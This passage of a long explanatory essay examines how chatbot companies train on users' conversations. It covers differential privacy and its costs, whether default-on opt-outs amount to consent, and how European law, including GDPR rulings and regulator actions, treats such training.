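The probabilities come from randomness in the training procedure. A small ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing the record barely changes the probability of any result. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget and explains that stronger protection requires more noise. The δ (delta) allows for a small failure of the guarantee. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a procedure that published each person's data in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

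If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including the vet's chat in the training data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^1, or about 2.7. If a model trained without the chat had a one-in-a-million chance of printing a certain sentence about her, the chance with it would be at most 2.7 in a million. The same limit applies to membership inference. An observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that her chat was in the training set can become at most 73 per cent sure, because 2.7 / (1 + 2.7) is about 0.73.

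| ε | Greatest change in any probability | Greatest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a developer protects each conversation with an ε of 0.1, a user with one conversation has strong protection, but a user with 50 has much less. Removing one conversation can change a probability by a factor of up to e^0.1, so removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to (e^0.1)^50, or e^5. That user's ε is therefore 5, and an observer could in principle become almost certain that the user's chats were in the training set. A company that advertises an ε of 0.1 tells its heaviest users very little unless it also says whether the figure applies to a conversation or a person.

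In practice, developers cap how much any one example can change the parameters and add random noise to the combined change from each batch. The noise hides the effect of a single example, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share. To protect users rather than single examples, developers first limit how many examples each person contributes, as Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per account for InstructGPT resembled this step, but a limit without noise does not guarantee that protection.

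If developers set a low limit on examples per user, they must discard much of what their most active users wrote, but raising the limit means adding more noise to hide those users. For one of their two methods, Ganesh and Charles recommend a limit equal to the median number of examples per user. They also proved that this method needs far less noise than previously calculated. Despite the noise, models with 350 million parameters improved after user-level private training on two standard datasets.

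### What the protection costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, at an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some. On a general-knowledge quiz, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent and the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40 per cent. The developers say VaultGemma is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. They warn that fine-tuning with differential privacy can't erase what a model memorised in ordinary pre-training.

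Even VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences, not people. The developers could include a document up to seven times, and they counted each copy separately. As with the 50 conversations, a one-sequence text that appeared seven times would have an ε of 14, which provides almost no formal guarantee.

Private fine-tuning usually reduces performance less, though the size of the loss depends on the measure. One common measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *PrivMedChat* (2026) applied differential privacy throughout RLHF for a medical chatbot and got perplexities of about 24 to 25, compared with 19.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), private training also raised perplexity, but it had no significant effect on how often the models wrote working code for tasks like those in the training data.

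A recent test of user-level protection used about 80,000 emails sent by 148 people at the energy company Enron. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports a perplexity of 15.71 at an ε of 5 and 16.78 at an ε of 1, so the stronger protection made predictions about 7 per cent worse by this measure. The average person had sent about 540 emails, so giving that person an ε of 1 by protecting each email separately would have required an ε of roughly 0.002 per email. The researchers kept the loss small partly by training the model first on public texts chosen through a private comparison with the emails. The model had 355 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in Llama 3.1 405B, so the result doesn't establish how much user-level protection would reduce a leading chatbot's performance.

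A model can also have good perplexity and still be less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that appeared after its original training, and had it write articles on the same subjects. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent of its claims about the AI topics were correct. This fell to 33.8 per cent at an ε of 16, a difference that might be due to chance, and to 31.6 per cent at an ε of 8. The original model, which had never seen these articles, scored 32.9 per cent. When the privately trained models had failed to learn facts, they made up others. On science topics, private training often gave better perplexity than ordinary training but less accurate articles.

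One alternative is to train on artificial data that reflects the real data only in general ways. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* found that private fine-tuning on real comparisons didn't sufficiently protect them from membership inference, in which an observer tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. When the model was trained instead on artificial comparisons generated under differential privacy, the observer did little better than guess.

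Apple described a related system in April 2025 for users who agree to share device analytics. The company writes artificial emails on many subjects and sends numerical summaries of them to some of these users' devices. Each device compares the summaries with a few recent emails and reports which summary is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails are most often the closest match and can use them to test or train its models. The real emails stay on the devices.

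Adding noise to each person's answer can protect their privacy and still leave a useful total. In a simple version of this method, each phone answers truthfully half the time and otherwise gives a random yes or no. If 8 per cent of 10,000 phones contain emails about tennis, about 2,900 will answer yes, and Apple could estimate the 8 per cent from that count. But a yes from one phone is weak evidence that it contains such emails, since phones with them answer yes 75 per cent of the time and phones without them 25 per cent. The ratio between these probabilities is three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Apple's real system is more complicated, and the company's description includes neither its ε nor any measure of the effect on quality.

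Differential privacy is harder to apply when a text concerns several people. The Enron researchers used only sent emails, partly to avoid deciding whether a message belonged to its sender or its recipient. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose training examples so that each person is connected with only a limited number of them. To use this method, a chatbot company would first have to know whom each conversation concerns. If ten employees paste emails from the same manager into their own accounts, a limit per account would protect each employee, but the manager could still appear in the examples from all ten accounts.

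## Is an opt-out consent?

Differential privacy can limit what a model reveals about a person, but using it doesn't mean the person agreed to let a developer use their conversations. A company that turns its training setting on by default gives users a real way to refuse, but relies on them to object. Someone who leaves the setting on may agree, may not care or may never have heard of it, so for most users an opt-out provides a right to refuse rather than consent.

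### What consent requires

According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025), meaningful consent is informed and free from coercion or undue manipulation, and comes from someone able to weigh the risks. It may expire as circumstances change, and people can't normally give it for one another. For a chatbot's training setting, the usual conditions come to this:

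- Informed: the user knows what the company may do with a conversation and what could go wrong.
- Specific: the user agrees to a particular use, not to whatever the company later finds useful.
- Given by an act: the user does something that shows agreement.
- Voluntary: the user can refuse without a serious loss, and nobody pressures or tricks them.
- Revocable: the user can change their mind, and the change has an effect.

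A company can meet these conditions to different degrees. It may also have a legal basis for training that doesn't depend on consent, so failing to meet them isn't necessarily unlawful.

### What users can find out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares six American companies' policies, using 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The Stanford researchers themselves found it hard to work out the rules. They conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. The evidence on default training is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

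The researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Nearly every company put some important facts only in secondary pages, such as help articles. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to these other pages. A user could therefore read the main policy and every email and still miss a new rule about training.

The main policies are also hard to read and keep up with. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and 3,463 edits between them. The policies were about 54 per cent longer than those for ordinary software and required college-level reading. The study includes 22 versions of OpenAI's policy from February 2021 to June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Many of the edits had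 nothing to do with training, but a user would have had to reread the policy each time to know that.

Clearer policies would solve only part of the problem. In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions about five AI companies, compared them with the companies' latest policies, and identified 3,137 gaps. About half were faults in the policies, most often a failure to address a feature specific to AI. The other half concerned users' perceptions. Lack of awareness accounted for 40.7 per cent of all the gaps, and outright distrust for about 9 per cent.

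Training by default surprised some ChatGPT users on Reddit, even though people who discuss privacy there probably know more about it than most users do. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, examined about 2.5 million posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users complained that the training option was "automatically checked yes", and others couldn't work out how to turn it off. Only about 1.2 per cent of the posts concerned security or privacy, perhaps because most users weren't worried or didn't know there was anything to discuss.

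No company could explain the risks completely because, as King and colleagues point out, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data, such as a chat. But patients can consent to surgery without knowing exactly how it will turn out. A company could explain in a few sentences that staff may read a chat, that training may use the whole conversation and that nobody can reliably remove it from a finished model. Users who knew this would be much better informed than most are now.

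### One switch for many uses

OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting combines several permissions. It lets the company use a user's question as a practice prompt for a model, train a model to imitate the reply, or have a contractor read the conversation. Someone might be willing to provide a practice question but object to a stranger reading about their divorce, and the setting doesn't let them agree to one without the other.

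The stated purposes are also broad. Wheeler reports that Anthropic's revised policy refers to an interest in ensuring that AI has "a positive impact on society", which could describe almost any training. King and colleagues describe a similar problem at companies with many products, whose notices are so general that they could cover anything a customer does. Microsoft's policy, for example, allowed it to train AI on data from Copilot and also from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with advertisements.

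A separate switch for each use would make consent more specific but give users more work. Knodel and colleagues warn of consent fatigue, in which people with limited time give each repeated request less thought. Five switches would help the people who read them, but might make others more likely to skip the whole page. The most useful division is probably the one users care about most, so a company could ask separately whether people may read a chat and whether software may learn from it.

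### Anthropic's pop-up

Until August 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to train Claude on a user's chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in", as King and colleagues quote it. On 28 August the company announced that it would begin training on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless users turned off a setting that was on by default. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up.

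Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, describes a screen with a large heading announcing updates to the company's terms and a big black "Accept" button. Smaller print below it asked users to allow training on their chats and coding sessions, next to a switch that was already on. Field expected many to press "Accept" without reading the smaller print. Users could press "Not now" until the deadline, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Reports from that week, including MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), give the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October, so the company evidently extended it by ten days.

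Critics objected mainly to the design. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* pointed to the contrast between the prominent button and the small switch, and to a faint "Not now". A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice that may not be in their interest. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* was milder. It reported that Anthropic wouldn't turn on data collection automatically, because users had to respond to the notice, and that refusing was "very easy".

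Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. It argued that users' data would help its safety systems recognise harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations, and improve later models at coding and reasoning. It also told users they could change the setting at any time.

The company had a point about choice. Existing users eventually had to respond to the screen to keep using Claude, whereas The Decoder notes that OpenAI had quietly made training the default from the start. A Claude user who read the pop-up and pressed "Accept" with the switch on gave reasonably clear consent. But the same button also accepted the new terms, which was required to continue, so pressing it with the switch on doesn't show that a person noticed the switch, let alone agreed to training.

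An invented example shows how much the design matters. Of 100 users, 30 read the small print, and half of those readers are willing to share their chats. The other 70 press the large button without reading. A third design replaces the large button with two equal ones marked "Allow training" and "Don't allow training". In this example, everyone reads those buttons and splits evenly, as the 30 readers do.

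| Design | Users whose chats become available | Users who knowingly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch already on | 85 | 15 |
| Switch already off | 15 | 15 |
| Two equal buttons | 50 | 50 |

The users' opinions are the same in every row. A company with the first design could report that 85 per cent of its users allow training, although only 15 per cent had decided to. A switch that is off by default leaves out 35 people who would have agreed if they had considered the question. Equal buttons would give Anthropic far more data than that switch, and much better evidence of consent than the pop-up it used.

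Even specialists can confuse the direction of the change. A footnote in King and colleagues' paper describes it as a move from opt-out to opt-in, although the main text correctly describes a move from opt-in to opt-out.

### How strongly defaults decide the outcome

Website owners face a similar choice. They can ask AI companies not to train on their pages by publishing a signal, usually in a small file of instructions for the programs that collect web pages. For many owners, the platform that runs their site writes this file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined more than 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany to see who had set the signal.

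Between 60 and 95 per cent of sites had the opt-out when their platform turned it on for them, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to turn it on themselves. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops, appears to have added the opt-out in a single update in August or September 2026. Shoptet now accounts for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Without its setting, the share of Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

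These figures show only an association, and owners who pick different platforms may also have different views about AI. But the gap is so large that those views are unlikely to explain most of it. A shop owner also isn't in the same position as someone discussing an illness with a chatbot.

Here the default protects people from training, and Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent" because a platform set the signal for its users. An AI company might reasonably object that shop owners who have never heard of the setting haven't refused training, but the same reasoning implies that chatbot users who don't know about their own setting haven't agreed to it.

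### Whether people feel free to refuse

Voluntariness is the part of consent that default-on settings come closest to meeting, at least where users lose nothing by refusing. People who turn off training in ChatGPT or Claude keep the same chatbot. But Gemini users who turn it off lose their saved history, and Americans who use Meta AI have no simple switch. Changing to another company may not help, because its terms are often similar. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default in September 2026.

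The wording of an opt-out can add some pressure. In its label, OpenAI says that sharing makes ChatGPT better "for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues call this guilt-shaming, because it makes refusal seem selfish. The term seems a little harsh for a claim that is probably true, but the label is one-sided because it includes a benefit and none of the risks.

Few users seem to opt out of training. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7 per cent had done so. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls, so about 157 considered a training opt-out. Of these, 14 per cent (roughly 22 people) had used one in their own emotional conversations, while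 46 per cent of those who considered an option to delete a conversation had used it.

Many participants didn't understand training, which makes it hard to conclude that people don't mind it. One participant couldn't tell whether their information would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Another said they didn't know enough about training to make an informed decision. Others understood the control and still objected, and 24 people described training as taking something valuable from them. One participant would have been far more willing to use the chatbot if they hadn't felt that they were "giving out valuable data for free".

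About one participant in six had given up on privacy controls and doubted that any offered meaningful protection. People who believe this have little reason to look for an opt-out setting, but they haven't agreed to training either. The high use of deletion suggests that many people will protect their privacy when they understand what a control does. The comparison is imperfect because people also delete chats for other reasons, such as hiding them from a partner or avoiding an embarrassing memory.

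The researchers also asked how each control would affect people's willingness to use a chatbot. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 69 per cent lower for the training opt-out than for the option to delete a conversation. The opt-out also ranked last of the nine controls for how protected people felt, apparently because it alerted some participants to a use of their data that they hadn't considered. These results compare the opt-out with deletion, so they don't show that offering an opt-out is worse than offering nothing. But they suggest that companies have an incentive not to ask clearly about training, since asking may worry users who would otherwise have stayed unaware of it.

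### Changing one's mind

A user can turn the setting off at any time, but OpenAI only promises to keep new chats out of training, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can remove a chat from a model that has already been trained. Knodel and colleagues think withdrawing consent after training is pointless as a way to stop a model from repeating what it has learned.

Consent can be valid even if it can't be fully withdrawn later. A volunteer who leaves a medical study can't usually withdraw their data from already published results, but most people would still regard the original agreement as valid if the volunteer knew this beforehand. The same could be true of a chatbot, provided the company explains the limit when it asks for consent, and not on a help page that users find only after changing their minds.

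There may be better technical solutions. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active. This control would make consent much easier to withdraw, but a developer would struggle to provide it individually to hundreds of millions of people.

Consent can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. A person who left the setting on when ChatGPT handled only text may now use ChatGPT for voice conversations and photographs. They made no decision about those, and if they never revisit their settings, the old choice will also apply to whatever the company adds next.

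### People who never had a setting

Chats are often about people who aren't taking part. The island vet might ask how to settle a quarrel with her brother and describe his drinking. She can turn training off, but her brother can't, and he probably doesn't know the conversation exists. Knodel and colleagues point out that she can't consent for him unless she has some recognised authority to do so.

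The more people write about somebody, the less any one user's refusal protects that person. If 7 per cent of users opt out independently of one another, and five users each describe the same manager, the chance that all five have opted out is

0.07^5 ≈ 1 in 600,000.

The manager's story is therefore almost certain to be eligible for training in at least one account. Leaving the switch off by default would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If 20 per cent of users turned it on, there would still be a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five had.

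In a group conversation, one person's decision can directly affect everyone else. When Knodel and colleagues wrote, any member of a WhatsApp group could call on Meta's assistant by typing "@Meta AI". They recommend leaving AI features off by default in encrypted messaging and considering carefully how a whole group could consent. They also argue that no company should train a shared model on encrypted messages, since encryption is meant to keep their contents between the people talking. Ordinary chatbot conversations don't have this protection, so a user who pastes in a friend's private message removes it without asking the friend.

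Companies can reduce these problems by removing other people's details before training, though a story may identify someone without naming them. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but it's of little use to someone who doesn't know that a friend has described them to Claude.

Children can't legally consent, even if they have an account and an opt-out switch. King and colleagues report that four companies appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence is mixed. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI trained on children's chats because these companies accepted users from the age of 13 and their policies made no exception for minors. The paper is inconsistent about Amazon, which one of its tables lists as not allowing accounts for teenagers.

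Microsoft said it didn't train Copilot on signed-in users under 18. Anthropic didn't accept anyone under 18, but it didn't require users to verify their age before creating an account. A 15-year-old who gave a false birthday would have counted as an adult. Even a perfect age check wouldn't exclude data about a seven-year-old whose parent asks a chatbot about the child's bedwetting. Parents make many decisions for their children, but a parent looking for advice is unlikely to think of the question as a decision about AI training.

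### The case for training by default

Chatbots improve partly because developers learn from real conversations, and all users benefit. But each person's chats make almost no difference, so people have little reason to go to the effort of volunteering them, even if they'd like others to. With a default-on setting, the company gets the data without users having to volunteer it, and anyone who objects can opt out.

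This is a good argument for collecting data, but it doesn't show that users consented. Health authorities count cases of infectious disease without asking each patient, and they justify this by the public benefit rather than by claiming that patients agreed. A chatbot company could argue the same way, but it would have to show that the benefit is large enough and that less intrusive methods wouldn't get similar results. It would also have to explain why a private company that profits from the data should be the one to decide. King and colleagues note that companies describe sharing as good for both sides but leave out the risks, which users would need to know to judge that claim.

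A shortage of data is a weak reason for the default. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025. If only 2 per cent had opted in and each had sent ten messages a week, OpenAI would have received 140 million messages a week. Meta saw one heart for every thousand messages. At that rate, OpenAI would have received 140,000 hearts a week, more than Meta's researchers used to train their chatbot. Anthropic evidently wanted more data than opt-ins gave it, but it built several generations of Claude and became a leading developer while it still required users to opt in.

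Data quality is a stronger reason. People who volunteer differ from people who don't, and a model trained on the volunteers may serve everyone else badly. Microsoft makes this argument, saying that more varied conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references. An opt-out also biases the sample, since it loses the most privacy-conscious users and usually leaves out business customers, but the bias is probably smaller if only 7 per cent refuse. A developer that asked first would need to recruit people from groups that rarely volunteer, which costs money.

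Safety is the best argument for using some chats without permission. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack is unlikely to opt in to training, so a classifier trained only on volunteers' chats would learn from few real attacks. This supports a narrow exception for suspicious conversations, such as the one Anthropic already has, but it doesn't justify training on everyone's ordinary chats, such as requests for help with a cover letter.

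In defense of opt-outs, the risk to any one person also appears small, since nobody has publicly shown a chatbot repeating another user's conversation from its training data. But a leak that reached one user in a million would still affect 700 of those 700 million. Some of the objections in Kwesi and colleagues' study had nothing to do with leaks, and storing data safely won't satisfy people who think a company has taken something valuable from them.

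### Asking first

Researchers have collected large sets of conversations by asking people's permission first. For WildChat, released in 2024, they gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to let them collect and publish their chats. PRISM, from the same year, is much smaller but more carefully balanced. Its researchers paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the answers, which produced about 8,000 conversations.

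WildChat shows that researchers can collect a lot of data with users' agreement, but its users found the chatbot on a site popular with programmers, so they weren't typical of the public. PRISM dealt with this by choosing whom to invite, but collected less than a hundredth as many conversations. Clear agreement also doesn't make data safe. Anyone can read WildChat, so its volunteers took a greater privacy risk than most ChatGPT users whose chats go into training. The volunteers also wrote about other people, who hadn't agreed to anything.

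King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for training. They also recommend that companies filter personal information from chats by default and never enrol children automatically. An opt-in would give much better evidence of consent than the present settings, unless companies again relied on a large "Accept" button. Judging by Lawenda's figures, very few people would look for the switch on their own, so companies would have to ask them directly.

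Paying users would answer the complaint about giving away data for free, and OpenAI already gives eligible business customers free tokens for sharing theirs. Individual users might not earn much. At a dollar for each comparison between two answers, near the bottom of Lambert's estimate of what human judgements cost, someone who made ten comparisons a year would receive $10. Payment could also put the most pressure on people who need the money, as it does with contractors who accept monitoring software to get work. Paying for ratings and corrections, which take some effort, would be fairer than paying for access to everything a person types.

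A company could also ask for consent again when it adds a new use, such as training on voice recordings, or after a fixed period such as a year. Asking too often would tire people, so it should save these requests for changes that matter. Between requests, it could keep relying on the old permission for old uses and leave new uses turned off.

When a user rates a response, the company has a good opportunity to ask permission to use that conversation. It could show the user which messages it would like to keep and let them send only the last question and answer, or nothing, instead of treating a thumbs-down as permission to use the whole chat. A user who rated a joke after a long discussion of a tax dispute could then share just the joke.

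## What does the law require?

Neither Europe nor the United States has a general rule requiring a company to get consent before training on users' conversations. In Europe, the company has to justify the training and let people object, and it is still unclear whether training on chats about health requires explicit consent. In the United States, the company's main duties are to tell users what it does with their data and keep its promises. Courts can override those promises, as in 2025, when a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

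### Why companies in Europe don't rely on consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives companies six legal grounds for using personal data. One is consent, which a person must give through a clear act. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. The same reasoning applies to a setting that allows training on a user's data and is on by default, so a company that uses such a setting needs another ground.

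OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data for its own purposes unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them. This ground suits developers because it can in principle cover everyone in a conversation, whereas users can't consent on behalf of the relatives and colleagues they write about. People can also withdraw consent without giving a reason, but they may have to give one if they object to the use of their data under legitimate interest.

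### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how to judge such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested. The opinion uses a three-step test, and a company has to pass every step.

1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative.
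2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest.

Chatbot companies should pass the first step easily, because the EDPB lists developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. Vague aims, such as Anthropic's stated interest in AI's effect on society, are riskier to rely on.

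The second step is harder. Suppose a developer wants a model to write better letters to insurers. The developer needs realistic requests, but not the island vet's name or policy number. If invented requests worked just as well, using hers would be unnecessary. The developer could reply that real requests reveal problems that invented ones miss. That justifies using some real conversations, but not necessarily all of them. The EDPB tells regulators to look closely at the amount of data.

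The third step depends on the kind of data, the context, the likely consequences and what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that a paragraph in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish that expectation. It suggests considering whether the company uses the data only to adapt one user's service or to change the model for all customers. Many users may not know which of these they have agreed to.

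The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive and unexpected. That case concerned data Meta had gathered about people across its services and other websites. Chatbot users, by contrast, at least know that the company receives what they type.

A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards, but only those that go beyond its existing legal duties count. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with invented ones, giving people time to object before training on their data, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. A switch that is on by default can therefore help a company justify training without consent, even though it does not count as consent. How much it helps should depend on whether people know about it.

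The EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case. A developer has a reasonable argument if it trains on a filtered sample of adults' chats and clearly tells those adults how to refuse. Its argument is much weaker if it trains on all chats, including children's, and mentions this only in a policy.

### The right to object

If a company relies on legitimate interest to use someone's data, that person can object under Article 21 of the GDPR for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The training opt-outs in ChatGPT and Claude are more permissive in one way, because users don't have to give a reason.

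Article 21 may cover more data than OpenAI's opt-out for ChatGPT users, which applies only to new conversations. A successful objection applies to any of the person's data that the company is still using, so a European who opted out in July could still object to training on chats from March. The objection would be hard to enforce for copies that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

The vet's brother also has a right to object, although he has no account. He is unlikely to use that right unless he knows about her chat.

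### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. Article 9 prohibits companies from using this information unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't an exception, but explicit consent is. Another exception covers information that a person has deliberately made public, but telling a chatbot something in a private chat doesn't make it public.

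Mixed data makes the problem worse. The EDPB quotes a ruling by the EU's highest court on data that a company collects in bulk without being able to separate the sensitive items. If the set contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies, the prohibition covers the whole set. Suppose one chat in a hundred mentions somebody's health. The chance that a batch of 1,000 chats contains no such mention is

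0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. Under a strict reading, a developer would have to remove health information from every batch before training or get explicit consent. OpenAI's public Privacy Filter, which doesn't look for illnesses, couldn't do this alone.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, read the rule less strictly and refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. It accepted legitimate interest as a ground, partly because users could opt out and Meta removed direct identifiers. It thought Meta had to act on sensitive details about other people only once the person concerned asked. The ruling was preliminary and concerned public posts, so it offers limited support for training on private chats.

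If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase data. The EDPB says regulators may also order it to delete the model, if that is proportionate. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models contain no personal data.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's case against OpenAI is the best-known attempt to punish a company for training on user data. It followed a leak of ChatGPT conversation titles on 20 March 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates its start to 30 March. The regulator, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding clearer notices and a form for objecting to training.

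In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the other allegations, including a failure to report the leak, an inadequate privacy policy and a lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

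The Court of Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. That article, written the day after the annulment, describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court's full reasoning appeared on 28 May and shows that the judges decided only that Italy had no authority to impose the fine.

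Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads any case that crosses borders. OpenAI had no European base when the Garante acted in 2023. In February 2024, nine months before the date of the Garante's decision, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier conduct, but the court held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator. Other national regulators had already sent their files to Ireland.

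ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. More than three and a half years after the ban, no European decision that still stands establishes whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for its training. Cross-Border Data Forum calls the Italian decision the only one of its kind to become final, although the Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. The Garante left the training of Replika's model to a separate investigation.

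### Ireland's preference for negotiation

Many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the country's Data Protection Commission has more influence over AI training than any other European regulator. In August 2024 the commission took the social network X to court for training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. The case ended after X agreed not to use the posts it had collected between May and August. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the inquiry had produced no final decision by March 2026.

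The commission has got quicker results by making requests. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites Politico.

A broader announcement followed on 4 December, in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on material from private emails and messages that users let AI agents access. The regulator reports that they have committed not to, and states that such training doesn't comply with the GDPR. Several have also promised not to train on health data and other sensitive information.

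These commitments concern data from connected messaging services. If the vet lets an agent read her inbox, her brother's emails should stay out of training. But the commitment on private messages doesn't clearly protect him if she types his story into a chatbot herself.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this approach as voluntary engagement, which aims to change products before they reach the European market. The approach is appealing because fines are slow to collect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the commission has fined companies of all kinds about €4.5 billion, but they have paid barely €20 million because a court must confirm each fine first. One drawback of negotiation is that users can't tell whether the promises apply to the services they use, because the December statement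 doesn't name the companies.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle the argument about legitimate interest by changing the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states adopted their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026).

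Their text includes a new Article 88bis, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. It would let companies process personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest, to develop and run AI. People could object to the processing whatever legal ground the company used. Sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

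Readers of the text disagree about how much this would change. KIberblick argues that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because that test is part of the article on legitimate interest. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), by noyb, the privacy group Max Schrems founded, says companies' interests would automatically prevail. noyb correctly notes that people could object even without the new article, so repeating that right adds no protection. But if the balancing test survives, a regulator could still reject a particular use, so companies' interests would not automatically prevail.

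Companies would gain most clearly on sensitive data, where their legal position is now weakest. A developer that hadn't set out to collect health information could train on a batch that included the vet's operation, as long as it deleted such details when it found them. It's debatable whether health details are incidental when so many people ask chatbots about their illnesses.

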